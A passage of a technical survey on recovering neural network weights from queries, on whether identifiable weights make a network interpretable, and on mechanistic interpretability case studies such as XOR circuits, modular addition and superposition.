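
Another approach is to train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the unknown network. This works for any common activation function, but training often gets stuck if the student has the same number of neurons as the unknown network. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four inputs and four neurons in which none of 20 students of the right size reached zero error.

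Larger students are easier to train, but they contain surplus neurons. Suppose a student reproduces 3 tanh(t) exactly, where t = a·x + b. It may contain tanh(t) and 2 tanh(t) as separate neurons, and also 5 tanh(u) and −5 tanh(u), which cancel for any u. Martinelli and colleagues argue that every neuron of the original must appear in such a student at least once, up to the symmetries. The cancelling neurons can have any input weights, so they differ from one student to the next.

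Expand-and-Cluster therefore trains several students, typically four times as wide as the original, and groups neurons with similar weight vectors. It keeps the groups that recur across many students and replaces each with a single neuron. A final round of training adjusts the weights. The method does not require the number of neurons in advance. In the example with four neurons, students with eight or more neurons led to exact recovery.

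Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 planted networks with 2 to 32 inputs and 2 to 8 neurons. They made these difficult by giving many neurons parallel kinks, so that the functions looked like checkerboards. With students four times as wide as the planted networks, the method recovered 118 of the 150. It found the right number of neurons in 111 cases and up to four too many in the other seven. Most failures were in networks with many neurons per input.

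They then tried to recover the weights of 15 trained shallow networks. Besides MNIST, they used FashionMNIST (images of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table shows some of the results. Softplus, ln(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of ReLU. The error is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the recovered and true directions), converted here to an angle.

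| Trained on | Activation | True neurons | Neurons found | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softplus(t) + sigmoid(4t) | 256 | 258 | 1.2° |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 133 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 72 | 1.7° |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 82 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | sigmoid | 64 | 68 | 4.2° |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 68 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 123 | 4.0° |

The method returned a number of neurons within 10% of the true number for ten of the 15 networks. It did worst on the ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, where it returned nearly twice as many neurons as the network had. ReLU has more symmetries than the other activations, which may make surplus neurons harder to remove.

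The method also recovered a trained network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, though the reconstruction had four extra neurons in the last hidden layer. Standard pruning methods, which remove unimportant weights or neurons from a trained network, could not shrink the large students to the right size without increasing the error.

These experiments used natural images as queries, so they did not require two inputs very close together. Most used the images the network had been trained on, but an MNIST network with 64 neurons was also recoverable from its outputs on FashionMNIST. The investigator still needs the network's numerical outputs, such as the probability of each digit, not just the most likely digit.

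### Which inputs to query

The training images were no longer enough to recover the weights when the network had 512 neurons. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this size on MNIST and applied Expand-and-Cluster to its outputs on the 60,000 training images. The students matched these outputs with an average squared error of about 0.0001, but their error on FashionMNIST was about 5, and the recovered directions were off by about 73 degrees.

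Beiser and colleagues suggest that 60,000 queries are too few for a network with 407,000 parameters. But each query returns ten numbers, one for each digit, so the queries returned 600,000 numbers in all. That is more than the number of parameters in the original network, but far fewer than the 1.6 million in a student four times as wide, which could therefore fit the data in many ways.

They tripled the number of queries by adding altered images. The type of alteration mattered a great deal:

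| Queries | Number of queries | Average cosine distance | Worst cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| With one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |

With rotated images, the method found most of the neurons but missed some completely. Adding independent noise between −1 and 1 to each pixel also failed. The method recovered all 512 directions almost exactly when the noise was one-sided, meaning between 0 and 1 for every pixel of some images and between −1 and 0 for every pixel of others.

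Queries reveal a neuron only if they move a·x + b across the curved part of its activation. Noise centered on zero has little effect on a·x because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. One-sided noise changes every pixel in the same direction. If a has 784 equal components and length one, noise between −1 and 1 typically changes a·x by about 0.6, while noise between 0 and 1 changes it by about 14. One-sided noise would not have this advantage for a neuron whose weights add up to zero.

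Beiser and colleagues also ran a test with only 5,000 images, which they used both to train the network and to construct the queries. They could recover networks with up to 32 neurons using unaltered images, and up to 256 when they added one-sided noise. To recover a network with 512 neurons, they also had to cut up images and combine the pieces in a three-by-three grid. That network has about 80 times as many parameters as there were images.

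### Planted and trained weights

All the simulations by Fornasier and colleagues described here used random weights. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* explains that random weights ensure that every neuron affects the output and that the directions are incoherent. Experiments on such networks can show that a theorem's bounds are too pessimistic, but not how often trained networks meet its conditions.

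The Expand-and-Cluster experiments do use trained weights, but their shallow image networks were easier in another way because they had fewer neurons than inputs (at most 512 neurons and at least 784 inputs). The planted network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons had 20 neurons per input. Success on both kinds of network does not imply success on a trained network with 20 neurons per input.

Training makes some arrangements of neurons more likely than random sampling does. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied how the arrangement affects recovery by gradient descent. They planted small networks in which the neurons' directions were as different as possible, random, or all within a cone of 22.5 degrees. A student network succeeded if its error fell essentially to zero.

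In almost every setting, students succeeded most often when the directions were very different and least often when they were nearly parallel. The results were similar for ReLU, softplus and tanh. Students succeeded less often with more neurons and more often with more inputs. The three kinds of network also differed in their biases and output signs, so direction may not explain the whole effect.

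Sandbrink and colleagues isolated the effect of the angle between two planted ReLU neurons by assuming unlimited data and no biases. When the neurons had opposite output signs, training could get stuck with both student neurons copying the same planted neuron, but fewer starting points led to this outcome as the angle grew. When the output signs were the same, training never got stuck under these assumptions. The difficulty of nearly parallel neurons with equal signs must therefore have another cause. They found one in finite data sets, where a student neuron's kink often moved past all the data during training and never came back.

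A neuron whose kink lies beyond all the examples is either dead (off for every example) or linear (on for every example). Training an ordinary ReLU network can also produce such neurons. The investigator can find such a neuron's kink only by querying more extreme inputs, which an interface may not allow.

Training is also likely to produce duplicate neurons. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) describes how a wider student trained on the outputs of a small planted network moves towards having several copies of each planted neuron. A network with more neurons than its task requires may likewise contain near-copies. Expand-and-Cluster would merge each group of near-copies into one neuron, recovering nearly the right function but not the original weights.

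## The argument that identifiability is a form of interpretability

Some mathematicians think that recovering a network's weights also helps people understand the network. In their 2019 paper on shallow networks, Fornasier and colleagues wrote that "unique identifiability is clearly a form of interpretability". They gave the claim a single sentence, offered no argument for it, and did not define interpretability. Before that sentence, they complained that training can end at any of many local minima, which makes a network's performance hard to explain and discourages its use in areas such as security. They repeated the claim in their paper on two hidden layers, again in one sentence. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* gives a different reason for recovering the weights, which is that a copy with the right weights also predicts correctly outside the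 training data.

According to *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, many networks with different weights can fit the training data about equally well, so it is usually unclear how the weights encode what the network learned. If a network's weights were unique and stable, they would be "a precise encoding that actually tells everything about its input-output relationship", which the paper calls a form of explainability.

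*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) adds the motive of "better understanding and control". It considers a network trained on a sample of another network's outputs. If the sample identifies the weights, every training run that reaches the lowest possible error ends with the same weights, up to the symmetries, whatever the algorithm and its random choices. But networks with too many parameters to be identifiable sometimes predict better, so a user may have to give up some accuracy to get unique weights.

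### The argument in steps

None of these papers sets out the argument in full. One can reconstruct it as follows:

1. The weights determine the function, because anyone who has them can calculate f(x) for every x.
2. The function determines the weights, up to the symmetries.
3. The weights are therefore a complete description of the function, with nothing arbitrary in it except the symmetries.
4. To have such a description of a network is to have an interpretation of it.
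5. So anyone who has the weights of an identifiable network has an interpretation of it.

The first step is true of every network, so it doesn't distinguish identifiable networks from others. Even when a network is full of redundant neurons, its weights determine all its outputs. Uniqueness adds the second step, which is a theorem for irreducible tanh networks. The fourth step is not mathematical, and its truth depends on what "interpretation" means.

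### What uniqueness adds

Suppose two investigators each fit a four-neuron ReLU network to the function 2x_1 + x_2. One finds neurons with directions (1, 2) and (1, −1) and their negatives. The other finds (2, 0) and (0, 1) and their negatives. Both networks compute the function exactly. The first investigator might report that the network compares x_1 with x_2, and the second that it handles the two inputs separately, but neither report is a fact about the function.

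Two investigators who identify the same irreducible tanh network cannot disagree in this way. What they say about a neuron also has consequences that anyone can check with queries. Take the network from the first section,

f(x) = 3 tanh(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) − 2 tanh(x_1 − x_2 − 1) + 0.5.

If one neuron has the direction (1, 2), its output is constant along the line x = (2t, −t), so the output of the whole network along that line should be a single tanh curve. The output there is 2.78 − 2 tanh(3t − 1), which has that form.

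A statement about the weights is a fact about f only if it stays true when the neurons are reordered or their signs are flipped. "The first neuron has a positive weight on x_1" does not meet this condition. A sign flip does not change the product of a neuron's output weight and its direction. For the first term above, this product is (3, 6) whether one writes the neuron with 3 and (1, 2) or with −3 and (−1, −2). So it is a fact about f that one of its neurons raises the output when x_1 increases.

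Uniqueness also helps with networks that are larger than they need to be. Adding a pair of neurons that cancel leaves a network's function unchanged, so *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* goes too far when it states that no other network, smaller or larger, can compute exactly the same function as a generic one. But once such pairs are removed, only one irreducible tanh network remains, up to the symmetries. Someone studying the larger network might spend a long time working out what a cancelling pair is for, although it has no effect on the output.

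### What stability adds

Uniqueness is not enough when the values are inexact, because very different weights can give nearly the same outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues distinguish identifiability from two stronger properties. Inverse stability bounds how far apart the weights of two networks can be when their outputs are similar. Stable recovery requires an algorithm that approximates the weights from noisy values, with a guarantee on the error.

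Such a guarantee makes statements about neurons approximately true. Suppose an investigator recovers the direction (1, 2), rescaled to length one, with an error of at most 0.05. The true ratio of the second weight to the first is then between about 1.77 and 2.28, so the investigator can say that x_2 counts roughly twice as much as x_1.

The same guarantee is less useful when there are many inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a typical component of a vector of length one is about 0.03. An error of 0.05 in the whole vector could reverse the sign of any one such component, so the investigator couldn't be sure whether that input raises or lowers the neuron's activation.

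Stable recovery of the function alone does not help here, because a copy with nearly the right outputs may still have neurons that all differ from the original's.

### Meanings of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense. Three of the senses Lipton distinguished are relevant here.

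A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. This depends on the model's size, and identifiability neither guarantees it nor follows from it. The two-neuron network above has nine parameters, so a person can simulate it in a minute with a calculator. The network with 784 inputs and 512 neurons that Beiser and colleagues recovered almost exactly needs about 400,000 multiplications in its first layer alone. At one per second, a single prediction would take more than four and a half days. The network x_1² + x_2² is simulatable but not identifiable, because its two directions are arbitrary.

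In a decomposable model, every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Uniqueness removes one obstacle to this, since there is little point in explaining a parameter that could just as well have been different, but it does not supply the explanation. A linear model is about as identifiable as a model can be, but Lipton warns against trusting its weights too readily. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight is unique for each set of inputs, but a reader who takes it for the effect of vaccination could be badly wrong.

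Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. One of Lipton's examples is a proof that training converges to a unique solution. This sense best fits the claim of Fornasier and colleagues, and the hope of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues that different training runs would give the same weights. The fit is still partial, because Lipton has in mind guarantees that also cover new data sets, whereas the recovery theorems assume that a network of the right kind produced the data.

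More recent definitions refer explicitly to the person doing the interpreting. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set three conditions for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time:

- the model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept;
- the concepts must fix the output, so that nothing else affects it;
- the model must combine the concepts in a way that the user can follow.

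If we treat the neurons as the concepts, a shallow network meets the second condition, because its output depends only on what the neurons compute. Identifiability does not establish the first or the third. For the third, Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which can be well defined but useless to a person.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes two people looking at the same model, whose output is high when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot reproduce this behaviour, but a researcher who can also handle a term such as max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) can, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher. Identifiability does not depend on who is reading the weights, so under the paper's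 definition it cannot be the same property as interpretability.

### Objections and replies

*A complete description can be too long to follow.* Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that we have every weight of a trained network and can inspect every step of its computation. Yet they knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding has so far required a compact description. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. No one has found a comparable list for Go. They suspect that networks for complicated tasks cannot be compressed very far, because much of what these networks must store is unrelated facts about the world.

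*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) replies that there should be some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values, though it may not be satisfying. Removing redundant neurons helps, but uniqueness limits how much, because an irreducible tanh network has no smaller equivalent. Any shorter description must be approximate, exploit a pattern in the weights, or describe the function as something other than a network. For example, a ReLU network needs two neurons and nine parameters to compute 2x_1 + x_2, but two numbers describe the function completely if it is written as a linear function.

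*A neuron's weight vector need not match any human concept.* Even a uniquely determined direction might combine age, income and postcode in proportions that mean nothing to anyone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with a method for finding concepts inside language models. The method provably identifies whatever varies independently in its training examples. If sentiment and topic always change together in those examples, it will identify something that corresponds to neither of them separately.

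One can reply that a neuron has to be found before it can be named, and that it helps to have something definite to name. When the directions are arbitrary, as in x_1² + x_2², an investigator can rotate them until they happen to match a favourite concept, which is impossible when the directions are unique. Joshi and colleagues add that a model may contain structure that people have no word for yet, so they may need to invent one. This reply supports identifiability as a starting point, but the interpretation still has to be done.

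Recovering the weights from queries puts an outsider, such as an auditor, at best in the position of the developer, who already has them. If having the weights were enough to understand a network, every developer would understand every network they trained, and Lillicrap and Kording's complaint would make no sense.

However, a developer does not necessarily know whether the weights are unique, and this affects how to read them. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a necessary condition and a sufficient one, both of which a computer can test by calculating the ranks of certain matrices. If the sufficient condition holds for a given ReLU network and list of inputs, every nearby setting of the weights that gives the same outputs on those inputs is a rescaled version of the original. The test does not rule out settings further away. The developer can therefore learn something about the weights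 from identifiability, but this does not yet explain what the weights do.

*Real functions are rarely exact small networks.* The recovery theorems assume that a network of known form produced the values. A patient's risk of disease, for instance, is presumably not a sum of 50 tanh curves. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* responds that a network can fit generic data exactly once its number of connections is roughly proportional to the number of data points. This shows that a suitable network exists, but not that it is unique.

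When a network only approximates the target, uniqueness can fail even if every candidate network is identifiable. Suppose an irreducible tanh network approximates x_1² + x_2² on the unit disc. Rotating all its directions by the same small angle gives a different network with exactly the same maximum error, because rotation changes neither the disc nor the target. Each of these networks has unique weights, but they all fit the target equally well, so two investigators could achieve the same accuracy and report different neurons.

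The objection is weaker when the unknown function is a deployed model, because that really is a network. But deployed models are rarely shallow, and they may well contain near-copies of neurons or neurons that never switch off.

### A weaker claim

Networks with random weights are perhaps the clearest counterexample to the claim that identifiability is interpretability. Nearly all the uniqueness theorems apply to them, but they have learned nothing, so even a perfect copy of their weights contains no algorithm to understand. Getting from weights to understanding requires a further assumption about training. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose one as a conjecture. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" holds that humans can understand the algorithms by which trained networks generalize. In a companion paper,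 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they write that good explanations answer why-questions and compress observations by exploiting regularities. By that standard, a list of weights alone is not a good explanation, because it does neither.

A more modest view is that identifiability is a precondition for interpreting weights. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, call it "a key property for ensuring interpretability". They study networks whose activation function is a power, t^r. With two inputs, two neurons and one output, their theorem guarantees unique weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for almost every network if r is at least 3. If r = 2, different weights can give the same function. For example, x_1² + x_2² stays the same when the axes rotate. With two outputs, r = 2 is enough. If the same two neurons also produce x_1² −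 x_2², rotating the axes changes that second output, so the function now determines the neurons' directions.

Even this view is stricter than necessary, because a reader seldom needs every weight to be unique. Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying the exact quantity a claim is about and then checking whether the evidence determines it. In the ReLU networks that compute 2x_1 + x_2, the directions of the neurons are arbitrary, but every network has slope (2, 1). We can therefore say that x_1 matters twice as much as x_2 without knowing which neurons the network uses.

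It also matters whether the explanation is about the function or about one particular network that computes it. If a developer switches off a neuron in one of those four-neuron networks and measures the effect, the result is true of that network even though others compute the same function differently. Uniqueness is necessary only for inferring the neurons from the outputs, or for claiming that any network with these outputs must contain them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm, and calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". The evidence must single out that algorithm, but it may include measurements inside the network as well as its outputs.

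Many explanations describe a network's behaviour without mentioning its weights, for instance by giving a simple rule that predicts the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network. An interpretability task specifies the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation, up to accepted symmetries, has the smallest error. The recovery theorems cover the special case in which the questions are point queries and the allowed explanations are networks of a given size. If the allowed explanations are short rules instead, several rules may tie for the smallest error even when the weights are unique.

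If the inputs to the ReLU neuron σ(x_1 + x_2 − 1) are always 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. We could describe this as a logical "and", as the smaller of the two inputs, or as their product. All three descriptions are correct for all four possible inputs, and knowing the weights does not make any of them more accurate. The query (0.5, 0.5) would distinguish them, since the neuron outputs 0 there, while the smaller input is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. But someone who cares only about inputs of 0 and 1 has no reason to query that point, and may be content with any of the three.

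Unique weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining a network's behaviour. The evidence needs to single out one explanation of the chosen kind, or leave only explanations that are equally good for the purpose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several competing explanations of the same network, even with full access to its internals, and asks whether an explanation needs to be unique.

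## Studies of how far known weights explain a network

Researchers who train a network have all its weights, so they can study what full recovery of the weights would leave unexplained. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, a complete explanation consists of an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow and a map from its steps to the neurons that carry them out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet, Maniu and Peyrard tested whether the field's usual standards allow only one such explanation of a given network.

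### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic gates, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into a single 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer can search through all its parts, and they did this in two ways.

The circuit-first search looks for circuits (parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output) that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. It then tries to read each neuron in such a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. These readings must be consistent, meaning that each neuron's gate must give the right result when applied to the outputs of the gates that feed into it.

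The algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results, such as "A or B". To test these neurons, one records their activations on one input, then runs the network on another input while forcing them to take the recorded values. For every pair of inputs, the network's output must match the formula's output after the corresponding change.

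In the circuit-first search, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas. Both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Another of their XOR networks shows how a single neuron can have two readings. One of its first-layer neurons behaves like this:

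| Inputs | Activation | Reading with a low threshold | Reading with a high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | low | 0 | 0 |

With the low threshold, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With the high threshold, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neighbouring neuron has the same three levels. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so we can assign NAND to either neuron and NOR to the other. The two explanations assign each neuron a different function, even though every weight is known. The circuit containing these neurons has 24 consistent readings in all.

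Arguably, the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, and both readings are crude versions of this. Some of the ambiguity comes from allowing each neuron only two states. But the circuit-first search also misses explanations because it never spreads one gate over several neurons.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, when the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that contained more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

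Changing the training did not reduce the explanations to one. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Noise in the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

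*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar failures in several popular interpretability methods, which can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If a method explains an untrained network just as readily as a trained one, its explanation of the trained network is poor evidence that training produced an algorithm.

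To go beyond logic gates, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what these layers do. Joining any of them to the untouched earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique, since several may work equally well for predicting or controlling what a network does. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

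They conclude that the present criteria are too weak for anyone who wants a single explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more neuron. They suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Under the circuit test, by contrast, a circuit passes if it works alone, even if the deleted parts also contribute to the output of the intact network.

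Later studies looked for the same problem in language models, which are networks trained to predict text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined openly available Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search found different circuits that computed the same function. This suggests that the ambiguity is more about where the computation happens than about what is computed.

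*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and got a less reassuring result, because the circuits it produced were not interchangeable. If a company has to explain its model to a regulator, the explanation may therefore depend on choices that the regulator never sees. Both studies could be right, since they varied different things.

Whether an explanation is unique may also depend on the question the model is asked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

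### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition are a more encouraging case, because researchers have turned their weights into formulas. Modular addition wraps around at some number N, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when N = 12.

The network receives two numbers, u and v, and gives a score to every possible answer n. It represents u as a point on a circle at the angle ωu, where ω = 2πk/N and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same for v, and it usually uses a handful of frequencies. To add the numbers, it has to add the angles.

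As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) recounts, Nanda and colleagues described one way of doing this in 2023, now known as the clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using the identity

cos(ω(u + v)) = cos(ωu) cos(ωv) − sin(ωu) sin(ωv)

and a similar one for the sine. The score for n is then cos(ω(u + v − n)), which is highest at the correct answer.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle at

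r · (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)), where θ = ω(u + v) and r = cos(ω(u − v)/2).

The network then doubles the angle to get θ. An absolute value is enough for this, so the network does not have to multiply the inputs. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

The two algorithms produce different patterns of scores. The pizza algorithm's score is |r| cos(ω(u + v − n)), which is weak when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because |r| is then close to 0. With N = 59 and two numbers 29 apart, |r| is 0.027 at frequency 1 but 0.999 at frequency 2. This is one reason for a network to use several frequencies.

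Researchers therefore reached different conclusions partly because they studied different networks. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention normally varies with the input, but theirs was constant, so it always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions.

### Inside the hidden layer

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the hidden layer doubles the angle by listing its outputs for every possible input, but this doesn't show how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin strips.

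Take a neuron whose weights are (cos φ, sin φ) for some angle φ. Given the midpoint, it computes ReLU(r cos(θ/2 − φ)). If we multiply this by cos 2φ and integrate over all φ from 0 to 2π, the result is exactly

(2/3) |r| cos θ,

which is the quantity the pizza needs, up to a constant factor. A real layer has only finitely many neurons, each with its own φ, so their weighted sum approximates the integral. With 16 evenly spaced angles, the error is never more than about 4% of the largest possible value. The explanation replaces a table of thousands of outputs with one angle per neuron and a reason why the neurons work together.

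*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a network that does not average its inputs first. Each neuron computes

ReLU(cos(ωu + φ_1) + cos(ωv + φ_2))

and contributes to the score for n with the weight cos(ωn + φ_1 + φ_2). If the angles φ_1 and φ_2 are random and independent for every neuron and N is an odd prime, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

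One can see why by averaging over the angles. The average contribution of a neuron is

(4/(3π²)) cos(ω(u + v − n)),

or about 0.135 times the clock's score, and the random differences between neurons cancel out in a wide network. The difference u − v has disappeared, although no neuron multiplies its inputs. So scores that look like the clock's do not prove that a network carries out the clock's multiplication. The theorem shows that weights with this pattern are sufficient, but not that training must produce them.

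*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a clock network and a pizza network and found the same, more abstract algorithm in both. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders can determine the number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4.

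A prime such as 59 has no suitable divisors, so the networks use an approximate version. A neuron with frequency 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together single out one.

The clock and the pizza are then two ways of carrying out the same plan, and both levels of description can be correct. This disagreement is milder than the one in the XOR network, where the same neuron was NAND in one explanation and NOR in another.

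### More features than neurons

In the modular-addition networks, each neuron has a fairly simple role. But a network can also represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input that is relevant to what the network computes, such as whether a text is in French. In this case, called superposition, a single neuron need not correspond to anything simple.

Here is a toy network with three features, x_1, x_2 and x_3, and two neurons:

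h_1 = tanh(x_1 − 0.5x_2 − 0.5x_3) and h_2 = tanh(0.87x_2 − 0.87x_3).

Three outputs try to read the features back:

ReLU(h_1), ReLU(−0.5h_1 + 0.87h_2) and ReLU(−0.5h_1 − 0.87h_2).

If a feature has the value 0.1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, the network does the following:

| Features present | h_1 | h_2 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0, 0.10, 0 |
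| Third | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0, 0, 0.10 |
| First and second | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05, 0.05, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature correctly, halves the values when two are present, and recovers none of them when all three are present. It works well only if features rarely occur together. A network with more neurons can represent many more features, because a high-dimensional space contains many nearly perpendicular directions.

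Wherever the second output is positive, it is an ordinary tanh network, so its exact values determine both neurons up to order and sign. Recovery would succeed completely, but the first neuron would still mix the features, rising with one and falling with the other two. The three features correspond to three directions in the plane of h_1 and h_2, and no choice of two neurons could give each feature its own neuron.

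### Splitting known weights into parts

If neurons are the wrong units, one can try to divide the weights differently. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which should matter for only a few inputs. Each matrix is like the a⊗a of a single neuron's Hessian, except that its two vectors can differ.

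The requirement that the parts add up to the original weights is not enough. Consider a layer that simply copies two inputs, so that its weight matrix is the identity. One way to split it gives one part per input:

- a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0);
- a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Another uses diagonal directions:

- a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5);
- a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

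Both pairs add up to the identity. If only one input is nonzero at a time, the split by input needs only one part to handle each example, while the diagonal split always needs both. If the two inputs were always equal or opposite, the diagonal split would be better. So the right parts depend on which inputs the network receives, even when the weights are known exactly.

The method learns to predict how important each part is for a given input. It then weakens the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output hardly changes. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right parts by applying it to toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. It identified these mechanisms better than its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It was also less sensitive to its settings and could handle slightly larger models.

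The predecessor, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), had already worked on a toy network that performs more computations than it has neurons. The paper states the method's main assumption, that a network's mechanisms combine by adding their weights. This was approximately true of the paper's toy networks, but whether it is true of larger ones is still an empirical question. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents an adversarial version of the method for language models.

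### Large models

Developers of large language models can inspect every weight and activation, but some no longer prioritize a complete account of how their models work. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

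Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Neither implies that a full account is impossible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

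Several researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but nearly all did after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

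Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a language model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92% of its neuron activations increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart.

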